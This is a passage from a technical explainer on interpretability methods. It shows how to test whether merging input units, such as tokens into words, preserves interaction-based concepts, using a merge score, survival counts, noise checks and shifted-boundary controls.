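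On one board, a group of four stones had a φ of 1.34, while a group with three of the same stones and one different stone had a φ of −1.71. Only interactions that contain all five stones count towards both scores, so the opposite signs do not mean that KataGo evaluates the three shared stones inconsistently.

Zheng and colleagues later asked five expert players to compare more groups with their own intuition. They left out groups of more than six stones, which the players often found to have a negligible impact. Some of the remaining groups did not fit human intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be because people judge a shape by looking a few moves ahead, while KataGo has learned regularities from far more games. The players said they had learned something new, although it would be stronger evidence if their play improved.

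### What else can change Q

The first complication is that φ and Q depend on how the explanation splits effects between AND and OR interactions. For the words "boring" and "disappointing" in the film review, the explanation with AND interactions alone gives a φ of +1 and a Q of 1/3, while the single OR interaction gives a φ of −1 and a Q of 1. The model and its outputs are identical, but the AND explanation suggests that the words are not a unit, while the OR explanation suggests that they are a perfect unit. The Lasso penalty would choose the OR explanation here, but if two fits of the same sentence give different interactions, Q can differ too. The individual Shapley values and the merged score do not depend on the split.

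Q can also be low when merging is harmless. Suppose we add a comma to the group "raining", and the comma has no effect on the output. No interaction contains the comma, so φ and Q both fall to zero, but merging the comma with the word would not change any of the word's effects. φ and Q are also zero for two words that each add 1 to the score and never interact, even though masking both lowers the output by 2. Merging these two words hides their separate contributions, but no effects cancel out.

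Q also depends on how we treat the variables left out of the analysis. If we analyse only "rain" and "-ing" and keep "cats" and "dogs" visible, Q for the pair is 0.40. If we mask "cats" and "dogs" throughout, it is 0.75. If we include all four tokens as variables, it is 0.47.

Higher-order interactions raise Q for every group because they are more likely to contain all of the group's members. Suppose a model has ten variables and its only interactions are of order k, all equally strong. Any pair then has a Q of (k − 1)/9, which is 0.11 for order 2, 0.44 for order 5 and 0.89 for order 9. A group of three has a Q of only 0.17 at order 5. The 0.425 for "rivaling blair" would therefore be high in a model with mostly pair interactions and low in one with mostly high-order ones. No single cut-off suits every model and group size, and Zheng and colleagues do not propose one.

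We can allow for this by comparing a group with others of the same size in the same input. For the running example, the scores are:

| Pair | Strength with both members | Total strength of the members | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "-ing", "cats" | 1.3 | 2.10 | 0.62 |
| "rain", "cats" | 1.4 | 2.35 | 0.60 |
| "rain", "-ing" | 1.0 | 2.15 | 0.47 |
| "-ing", "dogs" | 0.4 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| "cats", "dogs" | 0.4 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
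| "rain", "dogs" | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.29 |

The pair with the highest Q is "-ing" and "cats", which would make a poor unit for a readable explanation. The only pair that forms a word ranks third. Q is therefore better suited to testing a unit proposed for other reasons than to finding one. Q also cannot be used to choose the granularity, because a single variable always has a Q of 1, so picking the highest score would always favour the finest units.

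### Using Q to accept or reject a unit

Calculating Q requires the interactions between the fine variables, which usually means running the model on all 2ⁿ masks. By then, merging can no longer save computation on that input. Q is therefore most useful in a pilot study that tests a rule such as "merge the tokens of each word" on short inputs before applying it to long ones. This assumes that the model treats words the same way in short and long texts.

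1. State the rule before looking at any interactions, and collect short inputs to which it applies. Include every member of the proposed group, along with the nearby variables most likely to interact with it.
2. Extract the fine interactions. If the explanation includes OR effects, fit the split several times from different starting values. If some of the input is fixed background, repeat the extraction with the background masked.
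3. Calculate Q for the proposed group and for every other group of the same size. Ten variables have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and none of them needs further model runs.
4. Accept the unit if Q is above 0.5 and higher than for most other groups of its size, and if this holds for most inputs, for every fit and for both backgrounds. The 0.5 is a convention, and a study in which lost interactions would matter greatly should set it higher.
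5. If Q is low, look at the interactions that split the group before rejecting it. A member with no effect can stay, and so can members that only add to the output separately, provided that their individual effects are not of interest. Reject the unit if strong interactions split it and merging would cancel them or combine effects that the study needs to keep apart.

"Raining" fails this test. Its Q of 0.47 is below 0.5, and two other pairs score higher. The interactions that split it also include the two strongest in the example, and those two would almost cancel after merging. For this invented classifier, a researcher should keep "rain" and "-ing" as separate variables.

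## Checking whether concepts survive a change of granularity

Q tests one group at a time. A researcher who switches a whole analysis from tokens to words also needs to know how many of the reported concepts would remain, and whether more would disappear than between two runs of the same analysis.

### Recurrence across inputs

The main stability results for interactions compare different inputs or models, not different units. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 frequent interactions covered 83.0 per cent of the salient ones for faces and 68.7 per cent for motorbikes. They used the same nine parts throughout, so these figures cannot show how coverage would change with six parts or twenty.

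A concept can recur in every photograph and still depend on how the annotators divided the face into parts. For example, the left eye and the right eye might interact in all 50 faces, but if the annotators had marked "eyes" as a single part, none of the 50 lists of concepts would include that interaction.

Coverage figures from different granularities are also hard to compare. A random list of 100 interactions covers about a tenth of those possible between nine parts, but 78 per cent of the 128 possible between six parts. A fair comparison would use lists that contain the same fraction of the possible interactions at each granularity, or include the coverage of random lists as a baseline.

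Comparing interactions by order has a similar problem, because merging variables can turn an order-6 interaction into an order-3 one. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the test data and counted an interaction as generalisable if it was salient in both networks. More than 70 per cent of order-1 effects generalised, but only 32.75 per cent of order-6 effects. From these figures, a reader might expect the merged interaction to generalise better, although the model is the same.

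### No direct comparison so far

No published study appears to have extracted interactions from one model at two granularities and compared the resulting concepts. Ren, Gao and colleagues came close by enlarging the marked regions of a handwritten digit, but they checked only whether the interactions remained sparse, not whether the interactions remained the same.

*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) gives indirect evidence about merging tokens into words. It reports that Shapley interactions, which average over backgrounds, are weaker between tokens of the same word than between tokens in general, but much stronger within fixed expressions of several words. Merging tokens into words may therefore hide little interaction between them, while merging words into idioms hides more. The result does not show how often the interactions of a word's tokens with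 other words cancel each other, as the interactions of "rain" and "-ing" with "cats" nearly do.

Interactions can also change a lot when the units stay the same. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* kept the words of multiple-choice questions as variables and made small changes to the fixed background, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In its case studies, 60 to 80 per cent of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. An interaction counted as stable if it kept its sign and its effect changed by no more than a factor of two. Some of this instability may come from fitting the AND–OR split separately for each prompt. A test of granularity must therefore keep the background identical and separate the effect of refitting the split from the effect of merging units.

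### Evidence from scores for single variables

The closest evidence comes from studies that use methods such as SHAP and LIME, which give each input variable one score. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's outputs on altered inputs and uses its coefficients as scores. These studies can show that the choice of units matters, but not which interactions survive when the units change.

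In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) changed how tables of census data represented age and race. For one person, they divided age into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, although the classifier and the SHAP method stayed the same. Across their experiments, age's rank changed by as many as 20 places. The two datasets have only 8 and 16 features, so a change this large is possible only because the encoding gives each category of a feature its own column. A feature's rank therefore depends partly on how finely the other features are divided. Merging the White and Asian categories, or the White and Black categories, could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

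Some of those experiments retrained the classifier on the new representation, which could itself change the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) kept an income classifier fixed and grouped age into 3, 5 or 10 ranges, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. Before comparing the scores of 120 people, Patel measured how much they changed when only the random seed changed. Grouping changed the SHAP score for age by more than this rerun noise in all six conditions, with median changes 2.4 to 59 times as large as the noise, but changed the LIME score by more than the noise in only two.

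The order of the features hardly changed in Patel's study. The median rank correlation was at least 0.979, and the same three features typically stayed at the top. The drop from first to fifth place is compatible with this result, since it was a single case on different data. Because scores can change a lot while the ranking barely changes, studies should report changes in both.

Grouping ages makes the values of one variable coarser, rather than combining several variables into one as merging tokens does. Grouping ages also changes the model's input when nothing is masked. Patel proves that, for the version of SHAP in the study, explaining the model with grouped ages is the same as explaining the original model on altered data. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of changing the representation from those of changing the input.

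**Images.** *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) found that the regions LIME selects vary strongly with the superpixel algorithm. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compared a 7 × 7 grid with about 49 superpixels, using three fixed image classifiers and 1,000 photographs. The study measured how well each explanation predicted the effect of hiding parts of the image.

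They conclude that segmentation matters considerably and that the scoring formula matters little. The second conclusion depends on having enough masks. With thousands of random masks per image, the average quality scores of four formulas ranged from 24.0 to 25.8 per cent, but with 50 masks they ranged from 6.8 to 16.0 per cent. Because both segmentations have about the same number of pieces, they test the effect of where the boundaries fall, not of how finely the image is divided.

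Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) varied the granularity in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, using LIME with nine segmentations to explain one fixed classifier of scanned documents. The rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.79 with the same superpixels from the SLIC algorithm, and 0.93 with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Adding a grid to these text boxes lowered the correlation to 0.84 for a 4 × 4 grid and 0.62 for a 30 × 10 grid. Finer grids have more scores to estimate, which helps explain why they need more masks to give stable results.

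Their most direct comparison between units concerns identification codes, which the classifier can use as a shortcut. In 15 of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Whether the classifier seems to rely on the code can therefore depend on the segmentation. But the 15 documents were chosen by their text-box results, which favours text boxes. A balanced comparison would also start from the documents in which SLIC ranked the code first.

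Adding the background (the rest of the page) to the text boxes as one extra region lowered a measure of how quickly the predicted class recovers as important regions reappear, from 0.76 to 0.18. Part of the apparent advantage of text boxes may therefore come from leaving the background out of the analysis.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim in a conversation back to the earlier messages that support it. Tang and colleagues compared sentences with words as the units to be scored and found that the better unit depends on the method. They used a single language model and tested 62 claims from one dataset and 60 from another.

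The main measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well the recovered links between messages match the labelled ones. When the system used average attention weights, sentences scored 0.16 higher than words on the first dataset and 0.13 higher on the second. With AttnTrace, which scores attention on random subsets of the text, words did better, by 0.07 on the second dataset. These scores measure agreement with AI-generated labels, so they do not show which unit better describes what the model uses.

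### Predicting word effects from token masks

Comparing tokens with words gives a cleaner test than grouping ages or redrawing superpixels because every word mask is also a token mask. For example, a sentence of six words with 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 tokens has 4,096 token masks, 64 of which keep or mask each word as a whole. Running this many masks is feasible. Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, ran all 4,096 masks of 12-word sentences on six language models in about two to ten minutes per model.

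The researcher first runs the model on all 4,096 token masks and calculates the token interactions. The researcher then uses the merging formula to predict the effect of each set of words, adding up the interactions that include at least one token from every word in the set and none from any other word. For a pair of three-token words, there are 49 such interactions. Finally, the researcher runs the model separately on the 64 word masks, using the code intended for the word-level study, and calculates the word effects from those outputs.

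If the masking is identical and the outputs have no noise, the predicted and measured AND effects must agree for any model and any choice of boundaries, so agreement shows only that the code works. A gap means that the masking or another part of the input differs, the outputs are noisy, or the calculation contains an error.

Comparing the 64 pairs of outputs directly makes the cause easier to find. In the running example, suppose the word-level code replaces "raining" with one placeholder instead of two, and this raises the output for "cats" alone from 0 to 0.2. Four word effects change:

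- "cats" from 0 to 0.2
- "raining" and "cats" from 0.1 to −0.1
- "cats" and "dogs" from 0 to −0.2
- all three words from 0.8 to 1.0

The new effects still add up to 1.7 and match all eight outputs of the faulty run. The two runs' outputs differ only on the mask that keeps just "cats".

### Counting what survives

Once the two runs agree, the researcher can sort the token concepts by what happens to them when the granularity changes. The threshold must be the same fixed number at both granularities rather than a share of the largest effect.

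- A concept is absorbed if it contains two or more tokens that all belong to one word.
- It survives if the effect of the words it touches is salient and has the same sign.
- It cancels if that effect is below the threshold or has the opposite sign.
- A word concept is new if no salient token concept touches exactly the same words.

With a threshold of 0.15, the running example gives:

| Token concept | Effect | Effect after merging | Result |
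| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "rain" | 0.2 | 0.8 | Survives, but more than doubles |
| "rain", "-ing" | 0.6 | Part of the 0.8 for "raining" | Absorbed |
| "rain", "cats" | 1.0 | 0.1 | Cancels |
| "-ing", "cats" | −0.9 | 0.1 | Cancels |
| All four tokens | 0.8 | 0.8 | Survives |

Two of the five token concepts survive, one is absorbed and two cancel. Neither of the two word concepts is new. Weighted by strength, 29 per cent of the token effects survive, 17 per cent are absorbed and 54 per cent cancel. Researchers should report both the counts and the weighted percentages, because a count treats the weak effect of "rain" the same as the strong pair effects.

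The result also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the effect of 0.1 for "raining" and "cats" is salient, so "rain" with "cats" counts as surviving even though its effect has fallen to a tenth of its original strength. It is therefore worth reporting separately how many surviving effects more than double or fall by more than half, as the prompt-sensitivity study does.

In the 12-token sentence, only 10 of the 4,095 possible interactions can be absorbed, because few sets of tokens lie inside one word. The rest either survive or cancel. A low absorbed share therefore doesn't show that merging is harmless.

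### Telling losses from noise

Running a language model twice on the same input can give slightly different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) recommends comparing token probabilities across runs, since these can differ even when the model chooses the same token. Interactions are calculated from these probabilities, so they can also differ between runs that produce the same answer.

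Katar measured this noise by running 256 masks again in different batches. The standard deviation of the differences between the two runs, divided by √2, is an estimate of σ, the noise in a single output. If the noise is independent across outputs, the noise in an interaction of k variables has a standard deviation of σ·2^(k/2). For the gap between a predicted and a separately measured word effect, the standard deviation is √2 times larger. With σ = 0.01, the gap's standard deviation is 0.02 for a single word and 0.11 for all six.

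Noise is a much bigger problem for token interactions than for word interactions. Suppose a model has no interactions, but each output has independent, normally distributed noise with σ = 0.01. At a threshold of 0.15, we would expect more than 500 of the 4,095 token interactions to look salient, mostly those of seven to nine tokens. Among the 63 word interactions, the expected number is only about 0.1. A researcher who ignored the noise would wrongly conclude that merging tokens into words had cancelled hundreds of concepts.

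One remedy is to require each effect to exceed both the chosen threshold and three times its own standard deviation. In the same example, this reduces the expected number of false token concepts to about nine. Higher numerical precision also helps, and averaging repeated runs helps if their errors are independent.

The researcher should then run all 4,096 masks again and check how many token concepts survive without merging. If 90 per cent survive the rerun but only 60 per cent survive merging, most of the loss comes from merging. For a fair comparison, the token concepts should come from the first run and the word effects from the second. If both came from the same run, they would share its errors, whereas the two token runs have separate errors. Patel identifies the same imbalance in the comparison of age scores, where the original and grouped versions shared random seeds but the reruns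 did not.

### Shifting the boundaries

Even if most concepts survive merging tokens into words, they might survive equally well with the word boundaries in the wrong places. We can check this by keeping the block sizes but changing their order. Blocks of 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 tokens can be ordered in 90 ways, one of which gives the real words. The stored outputs are enough to calculate the interactions for all 90.

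The running example has three such divisions, again with a threshold of 0.15:

| Blocks | Survive | Absorbed | Cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "rain -ing", "cats", "dogs" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "rain", "-ing cats", "dogs" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "rain", "-ing", "cats dogs" | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping tokens by the real word boundaries preserves the fewest concepts. This is consistent with the low Q of "raining", although the two tests can disagree. Merging "cats" and "dogs" loses nothing here because "dogs" matters only when all the other tokens are present. Grouping "-ing" with "cats" also preserves more concepts than "raining" does, but few readers could make sense of that unit. The comparison can show that word boundaries have no special role in a model, but it is not a way to choose readable units.

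Shifted blocks are a better control than random groups of tokens because their tokens are still adjacent. Katar found that dividing a sentence into two parts usually separates fewer independent patterns of interaction when its words are in normal order than when they are shuffled. Real words could therefore score better than random groups only because their tokens are adjacent.

One sentence is not enough to judge a rule for merging, because the division into real words would occasionally rank first among the 90 by chance, even if word boundaries had no special role. The researcher should choose several dozen sentences before seeing any results and check whether the division into real words usually ranks near the top. Differences between divisions that are no larger than those between reruns should count as ties.

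### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token and word runs use different baselines or numbers of placeholders | Outputs differ only when certain words are masked | Mask every token of a word exactly as in the token run |
| The word-level code edits the text and tokenises it again | The number or identity of the unmasked tokens changes | Mask the original token positions |
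| The prompt, background or target token differs | Outputs can differ even with nothing masked | Use the same full input and output score |
| The researcher drops small token effects before merging | Predicted word effects do not match the stored outputs | Merge all the effects first, then apply the threshold |
| The threshold depends on the largest effect | An unchanged effect becomes salient or stops being salient | Use the same absolute threshold for tokens and words |
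| A new AND–OR fit is mistaken for an effect of merging | The outputs agree but the fitted lists differ | Compare the lists with the old split, then refit |
| Noise is counted as concepts | Many high-order token concepts disappear in a rerun | Set limits that account for the noise at each order |
| Examples are selected because one unit worked well on them | The other unit does worse on those examples | Choose the inputs before extracting any interactions |

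### What to publish

A reader needs the following to check the comparison:

- the full input, its tokens and word boundaries, and which parts stayed visible
- the model version, numerical precision, output score and masking baseline, including the number of placeholders for each word
- the outputs on all 4,096 token masks and on the 64 separate word masks
- the largest gap between predicted and measured word effects at each order, with the estimated noise
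- the shares of token concepts that survive, are absorbed or cancel, and the share of word concepts that are new, by count and by strength and for more than one threshold
- the same shares for the shifted boundaries, and the share of token concepts that survive a rerun
- for an analysis with OR effects, the stored split, the matching tolerance and the results of several fits

The outputs are the most useful part of this list. They take up little space, and another researcher can use them to test any other way of merging the 12 tokens without access to the model.
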